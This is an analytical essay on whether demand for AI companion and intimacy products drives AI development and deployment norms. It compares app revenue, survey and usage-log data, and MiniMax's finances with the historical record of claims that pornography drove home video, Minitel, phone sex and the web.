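# How demand for intimacy and companionship products may shape AI capabilities and deployment norms

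## What are AI intimacy products, and how large is the demand for them?

An intimacy product is any product offered to meet sexual, romantic or emotional needs. Pornography and telephone sex lines are long-established examples. A newer one is the AI companion, a conversational AI product designed or marketed to simulate a continuing personal relationship, in which the software plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are sold for many purposes, such as drafting letters and writing code, though some customers also use them for company.

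Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where more than 75,000 members discuss romantic relationships with AI. The partner is usually ChatGPT, which OpenAI never marketed to them as a partner. Much of the disagreement about the size of this market comes from whether estimates count only users of companion apps, which leaves these people out, or everyone who uses AI for company, which includes many who have never opened a companion app.

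The idea of AI companionship is about as old as conversational software. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and returning the words as questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing. The company Luka built a subscription business on that tendency with Replika, released in 2017, which lets users name a companion and talk to it over months. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in 2022, let users write and share characters. Companions then moved into general assistants. Elon Musk's company xAI added several to its Grok assistant in July 2025, including an anime girl and a sarcastic 3D fox. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified users, but abandoned the plan in March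 2026.

### What it would mean for demand to "drive" AI

People often credit pornography with driving the video recorder, paid telephone services and the web, and people now make the same argument about AI companions. "Driving" can refer to at least four separate claims, and one can be true of a technology while the others are false.

Intimacy customers may be early buyers who pay for a product while it is still expensive, clumsy and short of other uses, keeping it on the market until other buyers arrive. If so, sales records should show that intimacy accounts for a high share of purchases in the first years and a smaller share as other buyers come in. A high share ten years later would show only that the product had found a niche.

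AI intimacy products may also help fund AI development. For that to happen, they must supply a good portion of a developer's revenue, and the developer must spend that revenue on research that later serves other uses, not on advertising. The evidence for both would be in company accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax, which sells a companion app as well as general-purpose models, is an obvious firm to examine.

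A more ambitious claim is that companion developers solve some technical problems first, such as keeping a character consistent through weeks of conversation, and makers of other products copy their solutions. Proving this would take a dated trail of papers, code, patents or engineers who changed employers. Without that trail, being first is weak evidence, because separate teams often reach the same idea once the same components become cheap.

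Companion products can also influence norms, the shared expectations about which features a company releases, to whom and with what safeguards. This influence can make companies more or less likely to release a feature. Companions that remember their users may lead people to expect the same of ordinary assistants, while a scandal may lead companies to hold a feature back. ChatGPT's abandoned "adult mode" seems to be an example of holding back, since Lee and colleagues list ethical worries about AI companionship among the reported reasons for dropping it. To show such influence, researchers would need to compare what companies allowed before and after the suspected influence, and read the reasons the companies gave.

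The size of demand matters differently for each of these. A few thousand enthusiasts can be early buyers, and a single small company can have a good idea, but a source of money has to be large compared with the developer's other income. Total demand therefore matters less than how it compares with that income.

### What people spend

Appfigures, which estimates mobile app sales, put spending in the first half of 2026 at $162.8 million on 214 romantic or sexual AI apps and $164.8 million on general companion apps. If the two groups do not overlap, the total is about $328 million.

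A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, the category earned $82 million from 337 revenue-generating apps, 128 of them new that year, according to Appfigures data given to TechCrunch (reposted by BusinessGhana, 2025). If the two years' figures are comparable, revenue quadrupled in twelve months, but Appfigures may have defined the category differently each time. In 2025 it counted apps in which users talk to ready-made or user-made characters "meant to embody an actual personality". It also expected revenue for all of 2025 to pass $120 million, which is oddly cautious given the $82 million earned by June.

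The top 10% of the apps took 89% of the revenue, and only 33 apps had passed $1 million in lifetime user spending. Romance is prominent among the apps and aimed mostly at men, as 17% of the active apps had "girlfriend" in their names and 4% had "boyfriend".

AI intimacy products can attract many users while earning little from each. In *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?*, a note for Appfigures, Ariel (2025) estimated that Character.AI's mobile app had earned $11.5 million since its release, after Apple's and Google's fees, from 57 million downloads, or about 20 cents per download. Its monthly revenue, also after fees, first passed $1 million in August 2025, when the app had tens of millions of monthly users. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

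*State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), from the rival research firm Sensor Tower, had in-app revenue for AI apps of every kind on track to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026. The $328 million for companion apps is about 8% of that. The percentage is rough because the two firms use different methods. If one counts revenue after app store fees and the other counts what customers paid, the fees alone will distort the comparison. Still, companion apps clearly take a small share of what people spend on AI through their phones, though a larger one than most people would guess from press coverage of coding tools and office assistants.

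The app-store figures leave out a good deal, chiefly services that exist only on the web. Apple and Google bar pornographic apps from their stores, so the most explicit companion services sell subscriptions through their own websites, where firms like Appfigures cannot track sales. The figures also omit advertising income and web subscriptions to services that have phone apps. A person who pays xAI for Grok mainly to talk to its anime girl is counted, if at all, as a customer of a general assistant. Chinese users are mostly absent from Sensor Tower's numbers because, as *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* (2026) points out, they download apps largely from domestic stores that the firm does not cover. The app-store total is best read as a minimum, and nobody has a good estimate of the whole market.

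Market-research firms nonetheless publish forecasts of tens of billions of dollars for an "AI companion market." In-app revenue for all AI apps, including ChatGPT, was a little over $5 billion in 2025, and web-only services would have to be enormous to make up the difference. A present-day estimate several times larger than $5 billion must therefore include other products, probably general assistants, voice assistants, devices and business software, all of which can count as "companions" under a loose enough definition.

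Extrapolating the recent growth of companion apps gives a close to worthless measure of demand, because categories that start from almost nothing do not keep quadrupling. If the apps take in $655 million in 2026, twice the first-half figure, and that amount quadruples every year, as it seems to have done since 2025, they would take in about $42 billion in 2029.

### How many people use AI for company

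Surveys cover people whom sales figures miss, including those who pay nothing and those who use a general assistant, but they have their own problem with definitions.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", based on a YouGov survey of 4,031 of them in May 2026. The group includes anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. Two thirds of the group had used one to amuse or entertain themselves. According to the report's tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, 17% had acted out situations they might face, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. These are roughly 5%, 5% and 2.4% of all online adults.

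The share of people who call AI a friend also depends on how the question is worded. When pollsters offered three descriptions of the relationship, 45% of the "companion users" chose a tool like a search engine or calculator, and 17% chose something like a friend or confidante. When pollsters asked directly whether respondents considered AI a friend, 31% agreed and another 15% said it was more complicated than that.

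Where these people go for company matters more for AI capabilities and deployment norms than how many of them there are. When asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Google's Gemini and 1% Character.AI. By this measure, American adults get nearly all of their AI companionship, broadly defined, from products not marketed as companions.

Estimates of the US market depend on which users are counted and how many of them pay. If 27% of the roughly 250 million online adults in the United States each paid $20 a month, the usual price of an assistant subscription, the market would be worth about $16 billion a year. If only the 2.4% who used AI for romantic chat paid that price, it would be worth about $1.4 billion. Both estimates assume that every user pays, but judging by the Character.AI figures, almost none do.

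*Secret Soulmates*, a study from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, found that 10% to 15% of young American adults with a human partner regularly use AI romantic companions, and that another 20% to 30% have tried one. The study surveyed 2,431 people aged 18 to 30, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. Elon University's survey found much lower use. Only about a tenth of its companion users under 45, or around 4% of online adults of that age, had used AI for romantic chat at all in six months. Age cannot explain so wide a gap. The surveys asked different questions of different populations, and when a behaviour is rare, a few careless or joking answers change the percentage a lot. The lower figure seems safer to use, but the true rate among people in their twenties could well lie between the two.

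The best recent source on teenagers is *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France at the end of 2025. All of them had used a chatbot. Among the Americans, 30% said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialize, compared with 34% of the Brazilians and 13% of the French. Searching for answers was more common, at 67%, 82% and 70% respectively. In the United States, 40% of boys and 23% of girls frequently used chatbots for role-play, meaning conversation in which the AI speaks as a character, and 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw a chatbot as a potential friend. Because the sample excludes teenagers who have never used a chatbot, the shares among all teenagers must be lower.

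The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up. Gault also describes the 33% as having "an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, since a person can occasionally use ChatGPT for company without having an AI companion. Most users do not seem strongly attached. In most countries a medium rating of the relationship was more common than a high or a low one, though the share who rated it highly ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia.

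Young people who used AI for company were lonelier than others, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who used AI as a companion must have had human friends too.

Together, the surveys suggest that perhaps a third of young people have used AI for company in some sense, a smaller group do so habitually, and a few percent of adults use it for romance.

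### Why the same demand looks tiny in one place and huge in another

Survey answers record what people remember and are willing to admit. Usage logs record what they typed, and there the picture splits in two.

Companionship is a very small part of ChatGPT use. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes a 2025 study by OpenAI's researchers, which found that 1.9% of consumer messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games and role-play. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* cites the 0.4% figure and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the proportion of people with "parasocial relationships" with ChatGPT was "very small". Anthropic reported similarly low shares for Claude in June 2025. Conversations with an emotional purpose, including advice and coaching, made up 2.9%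 of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

These numbers are low, but they come from companies with some interest in reporting low numbers, and their categories can hide some companionship use. If a lonely person asks ChatGPT every night what to cook, a classifier would count the messages as requests for information. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 11% of use falls into a much wider category, "Expressing", which covers messages that neither ask for information nor request a task. That is a generous upper limit, since it includes idle play and thinking aloud. Personal use of all kinds has also been growing relative to work. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work-related share of consumer messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. However, all these figures cover only consumer accounts.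 OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the series to September 2026, still excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so companionship must be an even smaller share of everything that OpenAI's models do.

Role-play makes up a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and individual developers to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, where tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. By late 2025, about a third of the traffic went through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Role-play accounted for about 52% of that third, so role-play on open-weight models alone made up around 17% of all OpenRouter traffic.

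There are some reasons to doubt the 52% figure. It comes from an automatic classifier applied to a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and the classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Aubakirova and colleagues left prompts that fitted no category out of most of their analyses, which raises the shares of the remaining categories. They also counted all adult content as role-play, even when it involved no role-playing. Most importantly, role-play is much broader than companionship, since it includes uses such as text-based adventure games with an AI dungeon master. Nearly 60% of the role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content.

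The contrast with ChatGPT is still very large after those discounts, partly because OpenAI counts messages and OpenRouter counts tokens. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so a chat app normally sends the whole conversation with each new message. If a user and a character have 100 exchanges and each writes 100 tokens a turn, they write 20,000 tokens in total, but the model processes about a million because it rereads the earlier messages each time. A single question with a short answer might use 200. The long conversation is therefore 100 times as large as the question when measured in messages, but about 5,000 times as large in tokens. Real apps trim old text to save money, so the true ratio is lower. Coding's token counts are inflated in the same way, and by more, which makes role-play's share alongside it more impressive.

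The rest of the contrast comes from who uses each service. People with an ordinary question go to ChatGPT and never hear of OpenRouter, but the makers of character apps do. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract these developers because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and less tightly filtered. OpenRouter's user base is small, so their strong interest in character apps accounts for a large share of its use.

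The two may be close in absolute terms. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so its 0.4% is about 10 million messages. The ten largest families of open-weight models on OpenRouter handled about 34 trillion tokens over thirteen months. If 52% of those tokens were role-play, and each request averaged 5,400 tokens, as was typical across the whole platform, role-play came to about 8 million requests a day. Role-play requests were probably shorter than average, so the true number may be two or three times higher. This is a rough estimate, and I would rely on it only for the order of magnitude.

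Those proportions are from 2025, and the mix of models has changed since. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. In late 2025, role-play made up about 33% of the traffic on Chinese open-weight models, compared with 52% for open-weight models as a whole. If role-play's share of traffic on the Chinese models stayed the same as they grew, its share of all open-weight traffic has fallen, though the number of people role-playing may have risen.

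How much this demand influences a developer depends more on its share of that developer's own business than on any of these totals. On OpenRouter in 2025, programming and other technical work made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude, and role-play made up very little. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds. A new DeepSeek model that was bad at staying in character would have put most of the company's traffic on the platform at risk, while the same flaw in a Claude model would have had little effect on Anthropic's.

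## Did adult entertainment drive the adoption of earlier technologies?

In *Pornography Drives Technology*, Johnson (1996) made the boldest version of the claim, that pornographers had advanced every new medium from movable type and photography to videotape, premium-rate phone lines and the Internet. He was arguing against censoring the Internet and wanted readers to think of online pornographers as explorers, so he had good reason to state the claim as strongly as he could.

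Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, makes a more modest argument that adds a motive to the early-buyer claim. He argues that some people will pay for a costly, immature technology to get sexual material, particularly if they can enjoy it in private, and so become familiar with the technology before others do. Once the price drops and mainstream buyers arrive, sexual content becomes a small part of a big business. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, Coopersmith (2000) adds that its importance diminishes "relatively, but not absolutely", meaning that pornography sales can keep rising while their share of the market shrinks.

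American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), a magazine account of Coopersmith's research whose examples stop in the late 1990s, begins with 8mm film. Home movie cameras became affordable after the Second World War, and camera shops began quietly renting out stag films. A government report on obscenity later called these films a catalyst for the rental and purchase of projectors, screens and cameras. Answering machines are an odder example. The historian David Morton found that prostitutes were the main home users in the 1950s, when a good machine cost $800, or roughly $9,000 today. They were buying a business tool, though, and answering machines did not become common in homes until the 1980s.

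A fall in sex films' share of video sales is also weaker evidence than it looks that they drove adoption of the video recorder. Suppose a video shop opens with only sex films because the Hollywood studios refuse to supply it. Sex films will make up all of its sales at first, and their share will fall once the studios start supplying it, even if no customer bought a video recorder to watch sex films. Finding out whether these films drove sales of recorders also requires knowing what share of recorder buyers wanted them.

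### Home video

The videocassette recorder is the usual example, and it has the best data. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, and a much smaller rival, the Victor Company of Japan (JVC), introduced the incompatible VHS in 1976. According to American Heritage, sexually explicit tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases, and made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years. By the mid-1980s, their share had fallen below a quarter.

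Trade figures from the time fit that decline. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* puts adult films at 14% of the wholesale tape business in 1983, against 67% for films that had played in cinemas. The Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats* gives adult films the same 14% share of sales in 1984, worth about $100 million, and an estimated 25% of rentals. The rental figure probably better reflects what people watched, because Waterman found that rentals made up 80% to 99% of a typical shop's transactions.

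The same figures support Coopersmith's distinction between relative and absolute decline. Wholesale sales of recorded tapes grew from about $75 million in 1979 to $400 million in 1983. If adult films made up half of sales in 1979 and 14% in 1983, their sales grew from about $37 million to $56 million while their share fell by more than two thirds.

Most people bought a video recorder to record television. Waterman reports that surveys consistently found this to be the main use, and that American dealers received 10 million blank cassettes in 1979, compared with 2.6 million prerecorded ones. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, cite trade reports that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes. Pornography could therefore easily have made up half of the small market for prerecorded tapes while most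 owners used their recorders for television.

These numbers give a rough ceiling on how many recorders people bought for pornography. Americans bought about half a million machines in 1979, when manufacturers produced about 2.2 million in the two main formats. If a quarter of the American buyers ever bought a recorded tape, and that entire quarter bought their machines for pornography, they bought 125,000 machines, or about 6% of the year's output. Including people who rented, borrowed or copied tapes would raise the estimate, as would including buyers in Europe and Japan, for whom there are no comparable figures, but these groups would have to be large to bring the share from 6% to near half.

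Pornography's head start was also short. The University of Michigan's *Video in the Home* describes how Andre Blay, who ran the tape company Magnetic Video, set out in 1977 to sell Hollywood films on cassette. A year later RCA was giving away two of Blay's cassettes with each video recorder it sold. For most of the time that adult tapes led the market, buyers could also get some ordinary films, though the choice was poor.

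Patchen Barss, author of *The Erotic Engine*, argues that pornography buyers mattered to the early video recorder market even though they were few. Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* quotes him at length. Fewer than 1% of American households owned a recorder in 1979, and he says a market that small survives only if its customers pay a premium. Pornography buyers did so for both machines and tapes, which he thinks kept everyone from the manufacturers to the local rental shops in business.

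He is probably right about the rental shops and tape distributors, since adult films were about half of what they had to sell. The claim is much less plausible for the manufacturers. Sony, JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had been working on video recording since the late 1950s and sold plenty of other electronics. Production of home recorders rose from 20,000 in 1975 to almost 1.5 million in 1978, and about half of the 1977 output was sold in Japan. The recorder business did not need American pornography buyers to survive. Adult customers contributed little to the machine itself, but they helped create the trade in recorded tapes, which later became an important reason to own a recorder.

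### Why pornography did not pick VHS

In the more popular version of the story, pornography also decided which video recorder won. Sony supposedly kept adult films off Betamax while JVC allowed them on VHS, and buyers chose the format that had them. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, found that an executive of the television channel E! told this story to *Macworld* magazine in 2006. Two academics, Bakker and Taalas (2007), repeated it in *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* with half a dozen references, but conceded that reliable documentation was hard to find.

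Adult films came out on both Betamax and VHS. Barss found plenty of them on Betamax, and a member of the adult industry told Computerwoche, a German computing newspaper, that his colleagues had released films on both formats from the start. Sony sold machines and blank tape, and had no control over what other companies recorded on the tape. Hall suspects that the myth grew out of Sony's real but narrower policy of refusing to copy adult films at its own duplication plants. Film companies usually paid a plant to make thousands of copies of a master tape, and independent plants copied the adult films that Sony refused.

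The dates also don't support the claim that adult tapes decided the contest between VHS and Betamax. VHS rose from 44% of production in 1977 to 60% in 1978, when most American VCR owners had never bought a recorded tape of any kind. Recorded tapes did hurt Betamax after rental took off in the 1980s, because shops stocked the format that most customers owned, which gave new customers a reason to choose it. By 1985, almost 40% of video dealers in one poll carried only VHS. But by then VHS had led for years, and most of the tapes were Hollywood films.

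Cusumano and colleagues give a detailed account of how VHS got its lead, and pornography plays no part in it. When Sony showed Betamax to RCA in 1974, the machine recorded for one hour. RCA had just tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers and concluded that nobody would want less than two. Matsushita also thought one hour was too short. Sony went back to lengthen the recording time, and in 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence, saying the machine was not ready. It was also unwilling to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC was willing, and it let its partners help improve the design, so firms that might have backed Betamax joined VHS instead.

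In February 1977, RCA made the decisive request, asking Matsushita for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and raised the recording time from two hours to four in two months. Sony had reached two hours by then but took until March 1979 to get past four. Within months of RCA's order, most of the other big American brands had joined the VHS side, and by 1978 the VHS manufacturers had two thirds of Japan's video recorder production capacity.

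Hall gives more weight to price, arguing that competition among the many makers of VHS machines drove it down. Cusumano and colleagues found that basic models in the two formats cost about the same and that neither side kept an advantage for long. But price did matter in the American market in 1977, when RCA undercut Sony and forced it to cut its own prices. Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, was paying $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita.

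Betamax's fans still miss its better picture. Lennon's *Report on Home Video* (1980), written for the Canadian government, described the choice as one between a clearer picture on Beta and a longer tape on VHS. Hall puts the difference at 250 lines of horizontal resolution for Beta against 240 for VHS, and Sony lost that advantage when it slowed the tape to fit two hours.

### Minitel and the telephone

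Minitel, a French network of small text terminals connected to the telephone line, gave ordinary people online services more than a decade before the web. Coopersmith puts the sexual share of its early traffic at between a third and a half. Greenspun's *Computers and Sex in the 1980s (Minitel)* quotes a history of the network by Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, who say that the *messageries*, or chat services, accounted for up to 50% of all traffic.

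Those two figures may not measure the same thing. French users distinguished sexual chat, the *messagerie rose*, from ordinary chat, so an estimate based on all chat would overstate the sexual part. Chat also takes much longer than looking up a train time, so if "traffic" meant connection time, a fairly small number of devoted users could account for half of it, much as long role-play conversations inflate token counts on OpenRouter.

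The bigger problem for Coopersmith's argument is that Minitel had no costly machine for early buyers to pay for. The French telephone authority gave basic terminals away, partly to replace the printed phone directory. Sexual chat made the network profitable instead. Users paid by the minute, the services kept part of the money, and about 5,000 people soon worked in the business. Much of the income went to a few firms. The top twenty sites took 85% of the sexual connections and advertised so heavily that posters for sex chat covered Paris by the late 1980s.

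Sexual chat also benefited from privacy protections that the telephone authority had introduced because the regional press had attacked Minitel as a tool of state surveillance. A Minitel bill listed only the total connection time, so a spouse or employer could not tell which services somebody had used, and the services could not see who was calling. The sex trade was one of the first to profit from these protections, so they are easy to mistake for an example of pornography's influence on technology.

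Revenue from adult services was not enough to spread Minitel abroad or help it survive competition from the web, and France shut the network down in 2012. Minitel nonetheless appears on lists of technologies that pornography pushed forward.

Phone sex began in the United States in 1982, when the Federal Communications Commission ended the telephone company's monopoly on recorded messages. By 1996 it was a $2 billion business, according to American Heritage, and made up about 1.5% of all international calls. Almost every American home already had a telephone, so these callers had no part in making it popular, but they did pay for equipment in some distant countries. To avoid local opposition, operators moved their lines to these countries, whose phone companies charged a high toll, split it with the operator and forwarded the call to somewhere like Toronto, where someone answered it.

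The Pacific island of Niue ended up with 10,000 phone lines, four for every inhabitant. Guyana got as much as 40% of its gross domestic product from incoming calls, though that includes calls from relatives overseas. Frederick Lane, a lawyer who wrote a history of the pornography business, argues that the income let small countries build the telephone networks they needed to attract other industries. That may be true, but it isn't clear that lines that relayed calls to Toronto were much use to the islanders. As with AI companions, demand that was a tiny part of the whole market could matter enormously to one supplier.

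Bakker and Taalas also noticed that adult services stayed on premium-rate lines after other businesses had moved to newer media, because they could still make money from the old technology at very low cost. A large adult share of a declining market is therefore not evidence of early adoption.

### Payments and video on the web

The strongest claims about the web are that pornographers helped invent its technology. American Heritage credits them with some of the systems that verify online payments, with early investment in digital watermarks (hidden marks that identify a stolen picture), and with leading the way in Internet videoconferencing. A company called Virtual Dreams was putting half of its $700,000 monthly profit, or about $4 million a year, into interactive video. That was a lot for a small company but very little compared with what telephone and software companies were spending on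 similar problems.

Digital Trends goes further, wrongly claiming that adult sites had to adopt safe card payments years before Amazon or eBay existed. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, when the web had been open to business for only a couple of years, and Netscape, a browser company, developed the encryption that protects card numbers in a browser at about the same time. Adult sites were among the first to sell anything over the web, and they may well have learned to handle fraud and recurring subscriptions sooner than most, but evidence that other merchants then copied them is missing.

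Bakker and Taalas are sympathetic to the idea that adult content matters, but they found no evidence that the industry developed technologies of its own. They argue that it follows a nomadic pattern, arriving early, exploiting low-cost openings that bigger firms ignore, and moving on when the market matures. Their account fits the record better than American Heritage's, though the two could be reconciled if adult firms refined other people's inventions without patenting the changes.

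People who used the web for adult content look more important as customers. A Dutch study estimated that 690,000 people, or one in ten of the country's Internet users, had paid for online sex by 2003, when few people paid for any online content. Of the Dutch companies that broadcast video over the web, only adult firms and those serving other businesses made a profit. Homecall, a British Internet provider, reported in 2004 that 23% of customers had moved to broadband because of adult content, although its survey may be biased because the company sold broadband.

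Measuring what people used file-sharing networks for poses the same problem as it does for Minitel. Most of the files were music, but pornographic films took up most of the bandwidth, since a single film can be more than a hundred times the size of a song. Internet providers could have accurately described the traffic as mainly music or mainly pornography, depending on whether they counted files or bandwidth.

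Digital Trends suggests that pornography may have slowed the adoption of video on demand. In the 1990s, American cable companies relied so heavily on adult films for their pay-per-view channels that, in the magazine's view, mainstream studios looked for more respectable ways to distribute their work. Video on demand took off only when iTunes and Netflix offered large catalogues without pornography. The magazine gives no figures, and slow connections are an obvious alternative explanation for the delay. The mechanism is still plausible, and it runs counter to Coopersmith's, because the early customers make the product harder to sell to everyone else.

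### The predictions that failed

People who believed the Betamax story used it to make forecasts. When HD DVD and Blu-ray competed to replace the DVD in the mid-2000s, many predicted that HD DVD would win because adult studios preferred it, according to Digital Trends. Blu-ray won. The E! executive had said in 2006 that his company was backing Blu-ray because adult studios preferred that format, and Bakker and Taalas also reported that the big adult companies favoured it. Since forecasters claimed the industry's support for both formats, some of them were going to be right whichever one won. Steve Duplessie, an analyst quoted by Computerwoche, made the better prediction that adult companies would supply whatever format customers bought.

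Sony's PlayStation Portable, a handheld games console, played films on a small disc that any publisher could use. Within six months of its launch there were twice as many films as games for it, with adult titles in the lead. Sony called this "utterly undesirable" but said it could do nothing about it, which suggests it would have had little control over adult films on Betamax either. The discs met the conditions for success in Coopersmith's model, but film studios had largely abandoned them within a few years.

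Phone companies and adult publishers expected large revenues from pornography on the 3G phones of the 2000s. Phones became the main way people go online, but Apple and Google kept pornographic apps out of their stores, where games made most of the money. Adult studios also filmed in 3D, but 3D television still failed.

Virtual reality is the most recent case. Digital Trends reported that people were applying the old story about Betamax to competing headsets, and predicted that price, hardware and ease of use would matter more than adult films. Ten years after the first big consumer launches, headsets are still a niche product that people buy mostly for games.

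Histories rarely mention these failures. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* ran under a line saying that pornographers had "unerringly picked the winning media". Adult producers enter nearly every new medium, because their films are cheap to make and they have few other outlets to protect. Anyone who looks only at successful media will therefore find early pornography in almost all of them, but would find it in the failures too. A fair test would compare how every medium that adult producers entered early fared against the media they ignored, though they may have ignored too few to make the comparison possible.

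The underlying numbers are also unreliable, because the industry first had reasons to hide from the police and later had reasons to boast to investors. Estimates of the American online adult market around 2000 ran from $175 million to $1 billion. One widely repeated figure of 260 million commercial porn sites in 2003 was several times the total number of websites at the time, so it was presumably a count of pages. In 1978 a business reporter called it an "open secret" that sex was the biggest market for home video cameras, but historians can do little with such a claim. When Apple started selling video for the iPod in 2005, one adult site's clips reached a million downloads in three days and Apple's took nearly three weeks, but the adult clips were free and Apple charged $1.99.

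The home-video figures are better than these, since Waterman and the Los Angeles Times both give 14%, though both rely on trade reporting and may share a source. The "more than half" figure for the late 1970s matters most to Coopersmith's case but has the least visible support. It is believable, given how little else was on sale.

That early tape market is the closest parallel to AI. Role-play accounted for half of the tokens used by open-weight models on OpenRouter in 2025, and pornography accounted for half of the prerecorded tapes around 1979. These shares are good evidence of what some sellers relied on for revenue, but they don't explain well why either technology spread, since recorder owners mostly taped television and ChatGPT's users mostly ask it questions.

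The table scores each technology on the four roles. "Strong" means that figures support the role and no other explanation fits equally well. "Partial" means that the evidence is real but limited to part of the market. "Weak" means that there is little evidence beyond assertion.

| Technology | Early buyers | Source of money | Solved technical problems first | Changed norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
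| Home video | Partial: over half of early recorded tapes, but few of the recorders | Partial: tape sellers and rental shops, hardly the manufacturers | Weak | Partial: some shops faced legal action over adult tapes |
| Minitel | Weak: terminals were free | Strong: a third to a half of early traffic | Weak: private billing had another origin | Partial: employers bought filters |
| Phone sex | Weak: most homes already had a telephone | Strong in a few small countries, weak elsewhere | Weak | Partial: opposition pushed calls abroad |
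| Online payments | Partial: among the first to pay for online content | Weak | Partial: early users, but no proof that others copied them | Weak |
| Broadband and streaming | Partial: survey evidence from an interested company | Weak | Partial: early work on live video | Partial: stigma may have put studios off pay-per-view |
| High-definition discs | Weak: both sides claimed the industry's support | Weak | Weak | Weak |
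| Virtual reality | Weak: adult films have not made headsets popular | Weak | Weak | Weak |

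## Has companion demand advanced what AI systems can do?

Adult tapes supported video shops far more than they supported the makers of recorders. The accounts of MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, allow a similar check on AI because it both trains general-purpose models and sells two companion apps, Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. When it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it had to disclose what its products earned.

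### Did companion apps pay for MiniMax's models?

The figures below come from the draft prospectus MiniMax filed before its listing and from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue from the other consumer products comes mainly from Hailuo AI, a video generator, with small amounts from a voice tool and an assistant. Enterprise services are mostly metered access to the models, sold to both companies and individual developers.

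| Period | Total revenue | Talkie and Xingye | Other consumer products | Enterprise services | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.5m | 21.9% | none | 78.1% | $70.0m |
| 2024 | $30.5m | 63.7% | 7.7% | 28.6% | $189.0m |
| January to September 2025 | $53.4m | 35.1% | 36.0% | 28.9% | $180.3m |
| January to June 2026 | $116.6m | not reported separately | 36.6% including Talkie and Xingye | 63.4% | $296.9m |

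Companion apps were MiniMax's largest business in 2024, but they lost that lead before enterprise sales took off. Their share of revenue fell from 69.5% in the first nine months of 2024 to 35.1% in the same months of 2025. The enterprise share stayed at around 30%, and Hailuo's share grew to make up the difference. Enterprise sales then overtook consumer products, whose share of revenue fell from 71.1% in the first nine months of 2025 to 36.6% in the first half of 2026.

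That 36.6% includes the video tools, so it overstates companion income. If Talkie and Xingye earned between their 2025 pace and double that pace, they brought in 11% to 21% of revenue in early 2026. Their income has probably still grown, since consumer revenue doubled in a year, from $21.2 million to $42.6 million. This looks like the decline Coopersmith described for pornography, in which the share of revenue fell but the dollar amount did not.

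MiniMax spent far more on research than its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, brought in. Their revenue equalled about 1% of its research spending in 2023 and about 10% in both 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. These percentages overstate what the apps could contribute to research, because most of their revenue went on running them. In the first nine months of 2024, when they were the only consumer products earning revenue, the consumer business took in $13.5 million and cost $16.7 million to run, according to the financial chapter of MiniMax's prospectus. From 2023 to September 2025, MiniMax made a gross loss of about $2.9 million on consumer products and a gross profit of $18.2 million on enterprise services, which brought in less than half as much revenue.

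Over the same period, MiniMax also spent $143 million on promotion, mostly to win users for consumer products that earned $61 million. Investors covered the shortfall, providing about $1.5 billion in financing, more than three times the $439 million that the company spent on research. The apps therefore did not directly fund MiniMax's models.

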